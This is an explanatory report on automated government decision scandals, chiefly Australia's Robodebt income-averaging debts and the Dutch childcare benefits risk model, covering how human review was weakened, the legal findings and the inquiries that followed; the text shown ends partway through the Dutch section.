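# Automated government decision scandals and the human-review reforms that followed

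## What counts as an automated government decision, and what is human review meant to do?

An automated government decision is an official decision about a person, such as a demand to repay a benefit, that a computer system makes without an official judging that person's case. One such decision concerned Deanna Amato, who works in Australian local government. Centrelink, which pays social security benefits in Australia, claimed that it had overpaid her between April and June 2012 and that she owed A$2,754. It posted eight letters to an address she had left. She no longer received a benefit, so she had no duty to tell Centrelink that she had moved. She learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her whole tax refund, A$1,709.87. According to the *Explainer* (2019) from Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, Centrelink asked her former employer and her bank for the real figures only after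 she went to court, and then put the overpayment at A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt, the 10 per cent penalty on it and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful.

Her debt came from Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised hundreds of thousands of false debts between 2015 and 2019. Robodebt was part of a wider pattern. Between about 2013 and 2020, governments in Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and elsewhere let computer systems raise debts, accuse people of fraud and cut benefits, while the officials who used to check such cases disappeared or kept only a formal role. This report covers how those systems worked, what happened to the human checks, what the inquiries recommended, what legislatures enacted, and whether the reforms have held up through late 2026.

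Automated decision-making is long established and common in government. Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines* dates its use by Australian government agencies to 2001, and reports that 275 public bodies in New South Wales alone said in 2023 that they used it. Besides social security, federal agencies use it in migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements, according to *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* by the OAIC, Australia's privacy and freedom of information regulator.

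### Who decides, the system or the official?

Official definitions of automated decision-making are broad. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, covers any use of a computer system to automate part or all of an administrative decision. Its examples include making a decision, recommending one, writing a summary for the official and matching data. A Senate committee's list, in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, is much the same. This breadth suits drafters who want to hear early about every use of software, but it puts a program that cancels someone's payment in the same class as one that shows an official the relevant section of an Act. This report uses a narrower definition, in which automated decision-making happens when a computer system makes an official decision, or a step that fixes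 its outcome, without a person judging the case. When the system supplies information, a score or a proposal and a person formally decides, it is decision support.

Agencies divide the work between software and officials in three ways. Sometimes the system decides alone. Australian software, for example, cancelled jobseekers' income support with no one considering their circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*. Sometimes the system drafts a decision, such as the refusal of an application, and an official approves it. Sometimes the system only selects whom officials will investigate. Before Robodebt, Centrelink's parent department compared benefit records with tax records and found about 300,000 mismatches a year. It ranked them with a risk matrix, and officers investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so. Those figures come from *Centrelink's automated debt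 raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the independent official who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

An automated system can make a decision even when a person is involved in the process. Under the aged care rules that Australia introduced in November 2025, a human assessor collects information about an older person, but a tool assigns the funding class and the assessor cannot override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Under the definition above, the tool makes the decision. A tool that only selects cases for investigation can also largely determine their outcome if investigators treat everyone it selects as a suspect who must prove otherwise. Something close to this happened to families with high risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

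### Fixed rules and trained models

Two quite different kinds of software are used in automated government decisions. The first follows fixed rules, and people write out every step. The standard example is a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) uses. A lawyer can compare such rules with the Act to see whether they match. If they do not, the same mistake affects everyone whose case meets the same conditions until a person changes the rules. For this reason, the royal commission on Robodebt called that system "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

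Developers train a model on records of past cases, and the software identifies which characteristics were associated with fraud or error. The output is usually a risk score used to rank new cases. The score measures how closely a person resembles people in old files, which is weaker than evidence about that person. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that trained algorithms behave less predictably than hand-written ones and tend to inherit the biases of their data. If investigators used to look mainly at one group, the files will hold more proven errors from that group, and the model's scores will direct investigators back to it. Hand-written rules do not guarantee neutrality either. AIhub traces Robodebt, which ran on fixed rules, to a political culture that cast the responsible minister as a policeman of welfare.

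### Why income-tested benefits produce so many debts

Most of the scandals concern income-tested benefits, which shrink as the recipient earns more, usually by a set fraction of each dollar above a threshold. The agency has to pay people before it knows for certain what they earned, so it relies on reported or estimated income and checks this against employers' or tax records months or years later. Any difference becomes a debt or an underpayment. Differences are common because low-paid work is irregular. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites departmental data in which fewer than one in ten recipients had a stable fortnightly income. Debts can also arise from how the agency assigns earnings to fortnights. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, and one pay of A$300 covers work in two benefit fortnights. The benefit falls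 by A$75 if the agency counts the whole sum in one fortnight, but does not fall if it counts half in each. Carney notes that Centrelink's way of allocating such earnings departed from the law from 2004 to 2020 without anyone detecting it. Debts can therefore arise without a new computer system or a dishonest claimant. In 2016 the department sent debt notices to 1,569,911 people, and by Glenn's figures only about 8 per cent of them received theirs through the automated system that became notorious.

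### The legal terms

Whether a computer may lawfully make a decision depends mainly on whether the decision involves discretion, a legal power to choose among outcomes based on the person's circumstances. Statutes often signal discretion with the word "may", or with a test such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel also gives the example of whether a person has made reasonable efforts, the kind of question benefit officials ask about jobseekers. Even officials who agree on all the facts of such a case must still decide how much weight to give each one. An agency that programs a fixed answer has in effect refused to make the choice the law gave it, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. For that reason Australia's Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on administrative law, concluded in 2004 that automated decision-making is generally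 suitable only for decisions that involve no discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still tells agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent legal advice, but acknowledges that the courts have not yet said clearly whether a person must exercise every one. A 2026 bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines to include the exercise of a discretion.

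Statutes normally give a minister or department head the power to decide. Because they cannot see every case, they pass the power to officials, called delegates. When a computer decides instead of a delegate, Australian drafters write into the law that a nominated person, often the department head, "is taken" to have made the decision. Office of Parliamentary Counsel guidance treats this as a requirement of accountability, and it does make someone answerable for the result. But a department head may in law have made a hundred thousand decisions overnight without anyone having looked at the cases.

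The party with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if nobody produces any. In a dispute over a debt, that is ordinarily the party claiming the money. Robodebt reversed this. The department stopped using its powers to get pay records from employers, and if the former recipient sent nothing, the debt stood. Carney counts that reversal among the scheme's illegalities, along with its failure to apply the correct standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be. After her case, Amato said in Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) that "you need all the facts before you can demand debt payments from people."

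Someone who disagrees with a decision can usually ask for internal review, in which a different official at the same agency reconsiders it. At Centrelink this is an Authorised Review Officer. The next step in Australia is merits review, where an independent tribunal makes a fresh decision on the facts and the law. A court generally considers only whether the decision was lawful. An ombudsman takes complaints from individuals and can look for patterns in them, but usually can only recommend a remedy, and can be wrong. Glenn's 2017 report found that the Robodebt debts were accurate on the information the department held, but the government's concession two years later undermined that finding.

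Two kinds of inquiry examine whole schemes. In a parliamentary inquiry, members of parliament take written submissions and hold public hearings, and they may split along party lines. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Accountability and justice*, on Robodebt, followed five interim reports, included a dissent from the government's own senators, and called for a royal commission in its subtitle. The government appoints a royal commission, which has a commissioner from outside parliament and legal power to compel evidence. The one on Robodebt issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and heard 115 witnesses, according to the release carried in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It made 57 recommendations. The government could accept or reject any recommendation from either inquiry.

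### Where a person can act

People can affect an automated decision at four points. They write the business rules, which are the instructions the software carries out. They can also check a result before it becomes a decision, make the decision themselves, and review it afterwards.

The people who write the rules decide every later case in advance, so a mistake at this stage has the widest reach. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel names "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" as a risk of automation in general. This stage is also easy to neglect, because a programmer may not know the statute and a lawyer may not be able to read the code. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that agencies put both on the same team, together with people who know how the service runs.

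A check before the decision looks at one person's evidence. For Amato, it would have meant asking her employer for payslips. When Centrelink eventually did so, her debt fell to A$1.48. This check is the expensive one, and the one agencies are most tempted to drop. Making the decision is a separate step, and any discretion belongs there. An official might accept that the figures are right and still find a good reason not to impose a penalty.

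Review after a decision costs the agency least because it happens only when someone asks for it, but that person has to know about the decision and understand it well enough to object. It also corrects only the single case, and the rule behind it stays in use unless someone tells the people who write the rules what went wrong.

### What makes a human check real

The royal commission said of Robodebt's automation that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Putting a person back into the process can change nothing, so it matters what that person is able to do. In this report, a reviewer has real human authority when they can see the basis of a result, have the time and skill to judge it, can change it, and act before it does harm. The official guidance cited above contains no such list. It was drawn up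 for this reference as the standard that every system and reform described below has to meet.

Human review matters when the facts are in doubt, the law leaves a choice, or a mistake would harm someone. When the law sets a formula and nobody disputes the facts, no judgment is needed, and software will probably apply the formula more consistently than a tired official.

Reviewers cannot test a result without seeing what it is based on. An official who is given only a debt figure, or a high risk score without reasons, can agree or disagree but cannot find a wrong payslip or pay counted twice.

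Human review tends to fall short when reviewers lack time or skill. Before Robodebt, the department left about 280,000 mismatches a year alone because it could not afford the officers to investigate them, and an agency that automates to avoid that cost has little reason to give reviewers much time. Glenn also found that service centre staff did not always know enough about the new system to help the people who rang. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, suggest that even competent reviewers need more than an instruction to be careful.

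Someone counts as a reviewer of an automated decision only if they can override it, meaning change the result. Australia's aged care assessors met the people they were assessing and could see when the tool had placed someone too low, but they could not correct it. Disagreements were left to internal review, which is later and slower. By the middle of 2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's results, iTnews reports.

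Timing matters because people who live on benefits have little to fall back on. Carney relates that the Commonwealth Ombudsman has called even a short suspension of payments, with full repayment later, potentially "catastrophic" for people's ability to pay for food and shelter. Amato got her refund back with A$92 in interest, but only after Centrelink held the money for months and she sued the federal government. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it. That would help people who know about a debt, but Amato did not know about hers because the eight letters had gone to her old address.

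## How did Robodebt raise false debts, and where did the officers' check go?

Before 2015, when tax data suggested that someone had earned more than they told Centrelink, an officer investigated. Under Robodebt the person had to explain the difference, and if they did not, Centrelink demanded money. Officers still handled the cases in the scheme's first year, but they no longer collected the evidence that had previously shown whether a debt existed.

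### What officers did before 2015

The Department of Human Services, Centrelink's parent department, had compared its records with employers' reports to the tax office since 2004. Employers reported the total they had paid each person and the period of employment, but could give the whole financial year as the period even if the job had lasted two months. Benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, so the tax data alone could not show whether Centrelink had overpaid anyone.

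As Glenn describes the procedure, a compliance officer contacted the person and, if an overpayment looked likely, sent a legal notice requiring payslips or similar documents. If the documents did not arrive or were not enough to settle the question, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the fortnightly figures into a program that calculated the debt. Department guidelines allowed officers to spread a yearly total evenly across the fortnights, a method known as income averaging, only after they had tried "every possible means" of getting the real figures. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), recipients had often agreed that the average matched what they earned.

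All this took time, and officers left most mismatches alone. In late 2014 officials at Human Services began planning a review of 866,857 mismatches from the three financial years to mid-2013. They expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or roughly A$1,270 a case. The royal commission found the premise faulty because a mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already worked through the riskiest 20,000 or so cases from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The plan also depended on officers doing much less. By Glenn's account, the main efficiencies came from no longer asking employers for records and from having recipients enter their own information online.

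### How averaging produced a debt

The method rests on one division. The system took the total that an employer had reported and divided it by the number of fortnights in the period the employer had given:

averaged fortnightly income = reported total ÷ number of fortnights

It then worked out how much benefit the person should have received each fortnight on that income and raised a debt for anything Centrelink had paid above that amount.

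For example, a casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claim no benefit. The work then stops, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year the worker earns nothing, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit. Centrelink has paid the right amount. But the employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and dividing that by 26 gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the ones without work.

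Suppose the income test lets a person earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar between A$104 and A$254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. These thresholds are illustrative because the real ones varied over the years the scheme covered.

| | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
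| Benefit lost at 50 cents a dollar (A$104 to A$254) | A$0 | A$75.00 |
| Benefit lost at 60 cents a dollar (above A$254) | A$0 | A$447.60 |
| Overpayment in each fortnight | A$0 | A$522.60 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$6,793.80 |

The 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to about A$7,473. If the full benefit was less than A$522.60 a fortnight, the system would treat the whole payment as overpaid, and the debt would be somewhat smaller.

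Averaging can also make a debt too low. Someone who earned A$600 in each of 13 fortnights on benefit, declared none of it, and neither worked nor claimed for the rest of the year would really owe about A$3,674 at the same rates. Averaging over the year lowers the income to A$300 a fortnight and the debt to about A$1,334. Glenn acknowledged that some people benefited. He asked Human Services how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and learned that it had done no modelling.

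The people most at risk of false debts were those who moved between work and benefits within a year, as unemployment benefits are meant to allow. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission, notes in Austaxpolicy that students were also at risk because the tax and academic years do not coincide. Ms H, a complainant in Glenn's report, left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefit. The tax data showed her working for that employer for the whole financial year, so the system spread her pay into the months after she had left. Centrelink billed her A$5,874.53, but the debt eventually fell to zero.

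### From the pilot to the halt

The pilot began in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and covered about 2,600 people in two rounds. Only 40 per cent of people got in touch after the first letter. Staff calculated the debts by averaging, either before or during a phone call with the person. Almost 70 per cent of the reviews ended in a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546. Forty-five people appealed. By the time Human Services wrote up the results, its review officers had finished eight appeals and changed the debt in seven, although Glenn notes that most of the changes were slight. The department recorded the appeal rate as below normal.

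In July 2015 the department moved to a larger manual version, which processed 100,000 cases. Officers sent each person a letter asking them to ring within 21 days, and no longer wrote to employers or sent legal notices that obliged people to supply documents. Anyone who rang spoke to an officer who could hear an explanation and enter the right figures. If nobody rang, or the answer was incomplete, the officer averaged the tax data by hand and raised the debt.

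The online version, called the Online Compliance Intervention, began with about 1,000 people in July 2016. From September the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers used to investigate in a year. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. Software now matched the records, sent the letters, averaged the income, raised the debt and added the penalty. This was automated decision-making in the sense used here, because nobody judged the case before the debt took effect.

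Staff were left mostly to answer questions, and the department tried to minimise even that. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the designers deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to direct people to the website. The department did not plan to test the screens on users until 2017, after the full launch. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same earnings twice. Many people who logged in confirmed a correct annual total, not knowing that this triggered averaging. A security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S did this and received a debt of A$3,777.43, which later fell to zero. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people,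 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

In December 2016 and January 2017, reporters covered cases of wrong debts, some of which people first heard about from debt collectors. The department paused the system in January and redesigned it.

After the redesign, the department sent the first letters by registered post, tried to ring people who did not finish the review, passed more of the complex cases to officers, and printed the helpline number, though on the second page. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, written for staff of Services Australia, the department's successor, names the later versions Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income. The staff instructions for the first, released through Right to Know's *EIC online compliance interventions*, concern helping customers complete the online review. In *Handling of personal information*,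 Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, asked for easier ways to correct wrong data so that debts would be calculated from accurate and complete information. The redesign made it easier to reach a person, but it did not restore inquiries to employers as a normal step, and the department kept using averaging until November 2019.

### Why an average could not prove a debt

Under the Social Security Act, the rate of benefit depends on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The royal commission explained that this is meant to help people in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing, whatever they earn at other times. A yearly total does not show how much a person earned in each fortnight. Many different earning patterns add up to A$26,000 a year, and they lead to very different entitlements.

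A decision-maker who claims that someone owes money needs evidence of the debt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains that an average gave no probative evidence, meaning evidence that tends to prove the fact in dispute. A decision without any such evidence is "irrational" in the legal sense. Carney takes that ground from Justice Davies's Federal Court order of 27 November 2019 in Deanna Amato's case.

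Failing to answer a letter does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. They may have moved, be ill, or think their dealings with Centrelink ended years ago. The department argued that officials have to decide on the best information they have and can revise a decision when better information turns up, and that it had given people the chance to supply it. This defence was not absurd on its face, and Glenn accepted it in 2017. But the department could still have obtained better information by requiring employers to produce payroll records, which it had chosen to stop doing.

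That choice moved the burden of proof onto people who were badly placed to meet it. At least when the scheme started, the department told recipients on its website to keep payslips for only six months, but the reviews went back about five years. Some employers had closed and others would not help. Mr S said Centrelink wanted payslips from a company that no longer existed and told him it would not accept bank statements. The royal commission also noted that some people did not want an old employer to learn they had been on benefits.

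Two smaller steps also lacked a legal basis. Officials wrote "You need to tell us" in the letters, but did not issue them as notices under any provision that let the department demand information. The penalty required a finding that the person had failed, without a reasonable excuse, to report a change in income. Software added it to debts when people had not replied, so nobody had considered whether they had an excuse.

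### Was the computer to blame?

The manual version of 2015–16 is the best evidence against the idea, suggested by the name Robodebt, that a machine went wrong. Officers reviewed 100,000 cases, and whenever a person did not respond, the officers did by hand what the software later did automatically. The resulting debts had the same legal flaw. Paul Henman, whose work Carney surveys, subtitled a 2025 article on the scheme "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure".

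Those officers had no real authority, because they could not see the basis of the result. In July 2015, a year before it began to remove the officers, the department ended the check in which they sought records from employers. After that, an officer who doubted an average could ask only the recipient, who had not replied.

Automation still made things worse, most obviously through volume. It also ended the conversations with officers, which everyone who answered the earlier letters had had. Glenn thought the project's managers had undervalued the role of an officer capable of "listening to explanations, making judgements". His case studies show some of the difference. Six complainants had debts totalling A$20,597, which fell to A$1,717 once the department had reassessed their cases. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a fair sample, so the ratio is weak evidence about the scheme as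 a whole, but it does show how far a debt could fall when someone looked at fortnightly figures.

Reassessment could also go wrong. When Ms H supplied bank statements and an employment contract, a compliance officer mistakenly concluded that she had worked for the employer all year. Ms D requested a reassessment online and said she received a text message at two the next morning telling her that the original decision stood. An expert at the department later reviewed her payslips and cut the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

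### The legal advice

Government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme started. In late 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security policy and law, asked its in-house lawyers about the proposal. They advised that the law was based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In a minute to the ministers dated 12 February 2015, Human Services recorded Social Services' view that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

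By 3 March the paperwork no longer mentioned a need for legislation. The drafters of the Cabinet proposal wrote that none was required and that the department would assess income the same way as before. They did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The royal commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed so much in those few weeks. It also explained that an honest bill would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, which Parliament and the public would certainly have resisted.

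In 2017, after the press coverage, Social Services obtained a second opinion from one of its in-house lawyers, who wrote that the department could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had had the opportunity to respond. The lawyer cited no statute or case for this, and the royal commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the advice. In 2018 the new head of Human Services, Renee Leon, raised the question with her chief counsel, Annette Musolino. The royal commission found that Musolino overstated the arguments for lawfulness in her reply, though an anti-corruption investigation later concluded that she had not acted corruptly. In September 2019, more than four years after the pilot, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The commission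 found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality", according to an extract in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

### Tribunals that decided one case at a time

People who contested averaged debts could win, but the scheme continued regardless. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions in which the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, then Australia's general merits review body, rejected averaging.

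A tribunal member could set aside one person's debt but could not order the department to stop averaging everyone else's income. To have a wider effect, a decision had to reach the officials responsible for the rule or lawyers who could use it for other clients, and it could not be relied on to reach either group. The royal commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-tier social security decisions, and that the agency set up a system for alerting senior officials to such cases.

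Carney sat part-time on the tribunal and its predecessors for nearly forty years and was among the members who ruled Robodebt unlawful. He says the government was "gaming" tribunal decisions and the early Federal Court test cases. The department could accept losing one debt at a time, and most people never appealed.

### What the Ombudsman was told

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme. His office received 241 complaints about debts from the online system between November 2016 and January 2017, and it opened an investigation in early 2017. In his report that April, he wrote that it was unreasonable to expect people to find evidence from six or seven years earlier. He urged the department to use its powers to get records for people who could not, and suggested that it reconsider who should bear the risk of incomplete information. But he did not say that averaging was unlawful,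 and the government could go on using it.

In about 20 per cent of cases, people explained the mismatch and owed nothing. Journalists called this an error rate, and Glenn replied that it was much the same under the old manual process. His comparison was fair but limited, because the 20 per cent covered only people who had answered and cleared themselves. It left out anyone with a false debt who never received the letter.

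The report was mild partly because officials misled the Ombudsman's office. According to the royal commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, did not mention the 2014 legal advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. When the office pressed for earlier advice in February, Social Services handed it over but said legislation was no longer needed because Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax data. In fact, that opportunity had been part of the plan from the beginning. The officials also withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the 2014 advice concerned the same scheme.

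The deception does not explain everything. Glenn's office had the 2014 advice before it published, and the royal commission thought the accompanying explanation "made no sense" even on its own terms. In an April 2019 follow-up, the then Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, was "pleased" to find "significant progress" on the eight recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). Seven months later the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt.

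### Courts, refunds and the number of victims

Amato's case ended the scheme in practice, because the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. The government later cancelled the debts based wholly or partly on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, followed, and in 2021 its judge, Justice Murphy, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

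Published counts of the victims range from 381,000 to more than half a million, largely because they count different groups. Carney, using the royal commission's figures, counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, so many people had more than one. The "more than 500,000 victims" in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* is evidently the same count, rounded. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, the smaller group who had paid or had money taken from them. The same article quotes Bill Shorten, the minister then responsible for Centrelink, as putting the number of victims at 433,000, which appears to be an earlier class-action count of people with unlawful debts.

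The sums of money differ for a similar reason. Carney estimates that the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. It had recovered A$750 million, so the other A$1 billion or so was probably demands that nobody had yet paid. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, and brought Carney's total to A$2.4 billion. The original budget measure, of which Robodebt was the largest part, was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

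Refunds could not undo much of the harm. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms C received a debt of A$4,386.09 and spent hours on the phone to Centrelink. She missed shifts, lost her job and wrote to the minister that she was having suicidal thoughts. On reassessment, her debt came to A$507.55. The royal commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

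### What happened to the officials

In July 2023, in a sealed chapter of its report, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal agency that investigates serious corruption in government. In April 2024 the agency decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the head of the agency had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and concluded in February 2025 that all six deserved investigation. The investigators took evidence in private over 35 days.

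In *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled the Social Services officers preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, Musolino, former Human Services head Kathryn Campbell or Catherine Halbert of Social Services.

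The royal commission had been harsher on those four. It had found, for instance, that Campbell was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee. The later investigation addressed a different question, whether each person's conduct met the statutory definition of corruption, and it covered only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer them to the Director of Public Prosecutions because it makes findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and because prosecutors cannot legally use key admissions from its investigation. The agency made no recommendations of its own because the government had already carried out the royal commission's proposals on Cabinet submissions and on how departments answer the Ombudsman.

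## What did the human reviewers in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal know and decide?

Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to pick out childcare benefit applications likely to contain errors, and an official still examined each one it selected. Unlike Robodebt's software, the model did not calculate debts. Officials decided what each parent should get, but they did not know the model's score or the reason for it. They also worked under a rule that meant a parent who failed to account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit.

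### A benefit paid in advance

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can get back part of what they pay a registered childcare provider. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for a low-income household and a third for a high-income one. The parent pays the rest, known as the own contribution. The tax authority's Benefits division paid in advance, based on the parent's own estimates of income and childcare hours, and settled any difference after the year ended. Low-income families received the most and therefore had the most to repay.

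The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counts about 583,000 households that receive the benefit. In July 2020 it published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its investigation of how the Benefits division handled applicants' nationality. The report describes a system built largely on trust, in which the division had to pay within eight weeks and checked claims later. Criminals exploited this. In what the Dutch press called the Bulgarian fraud, a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing the division to fight fraud since 2011, and the pressure increased when the Bulgarian case became a scandal in 2013. The division started using the model that April.

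### What the model learned from officials

The fullest official description of the model is a November 2021 letter to parliament from the junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Staff of the Benefits division built the model for childcare benefit and rent benefit, and trained it on thousands of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. For childcare benefit, the characteristics it weighed, or "indicators", included the type of care, the distance between home and nursery, income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, and whether the applicant had a partner.

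The division ran the model once a month, before it paid people:

1. The payment system drafted decisions on new applications and on changes to existing ones.
2. The model gave each draft a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2.
3. Software removed some cases, for example those in which the parent had already lodged an objection.
4. Officials received the highest-scoring cases that were left, as many as they had time to examine.

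Accounts differ on how many applications were selected for manual review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was told both that officials received the 100 highest scores and that they checked, in principle, everything above 0.8. The benefits agency, now separate from the tax authority, later counted about 26,000 childcare applications over the model's whole life, or roughly 325 a month, and about 67,000 for rent benefit. It gave those totals in its study of what happened to the people selected, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

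An "error" in the training data was anything an official had earlier labelled as one. In a second letter, from December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) explained that staff had taken some of the first examples from the forerunner of the division's fraud blacklist. Later they added the results of checks on people the model had selected and on people officials had put on a watch list. Past strictness towards some families could therefore affect the model's later scores. Staff also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have weakened this effect, but the letters do not give the number.

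One strong indicator in the model was how much parents contributed to their childcare costs, because officials had found errors more often among parents who contributed little. These were largely parents on low incomes, so the model treated a trait associated with low income as a sign of error.

### How nationality entered the score

The model also used the indicator "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the risk score. Staff had included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality had more trouble with the forms. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after the division explained it, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019 because it no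 longer helped to predict errors.

The model scored Dutch citizens the same whether or not they had a second nationality, contrary to some accounts of the scandal. The division did unlawfully keep records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which probably caused the confusion.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted that nationality is partly relevant to the benefit, since a foreign parent qualifies only with lawful residence. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and only separated Dutch from non-Dutch. The authority held that the division could have used less intrusive information, and that its use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International went further and called it racial profiling. The Dutch government replied to Amnesty that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. That argument is hard to follow,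 because the model gave people without Dutch nationality a higher score.

In 2022 a government analysis found that another indicator, "age-BSN", named after the Dutch citizen service number, had also had a discriminatory effect. After the citizenship indicator was removed, the thousand highest childcare scores in one month of 2019 still belonged disproportionately to people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes under €20,000. *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official overview of the people the model selected, shows that 23 per cent of them had a partner, against 86 per cent in the comparison group. The state secretary attributed part of the imbalance to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias.

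### What the officials saw and what they did

The state secretary and the data protection authority both confirm that the officials who examined the selected cases did not know why those cases had been selected. The state secretary adds that the officials did not know the score either. Hiding a score has some merit, because an official who cannot see it cannot simply defer to it. But the officials still knew that someone or something had picked out the file. Without the reason, they could not ask the parent the obvious question, such as why the nursery was so far from home, and learn that it was, for example, next to her work.

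Officials checked the selected applications against the legal conditions and asked for evidence of working hours, the provider's registration and payment of the parents' own contribution. They chose how much evidence to request, sometimes a few documents and sometimes complete records for a longer period. They could approve the application, reduce the benefit or stop it. They reduced or stopped it in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The other parents kept the amount they had claimed or got more, so selection made a loss likely but not certain.

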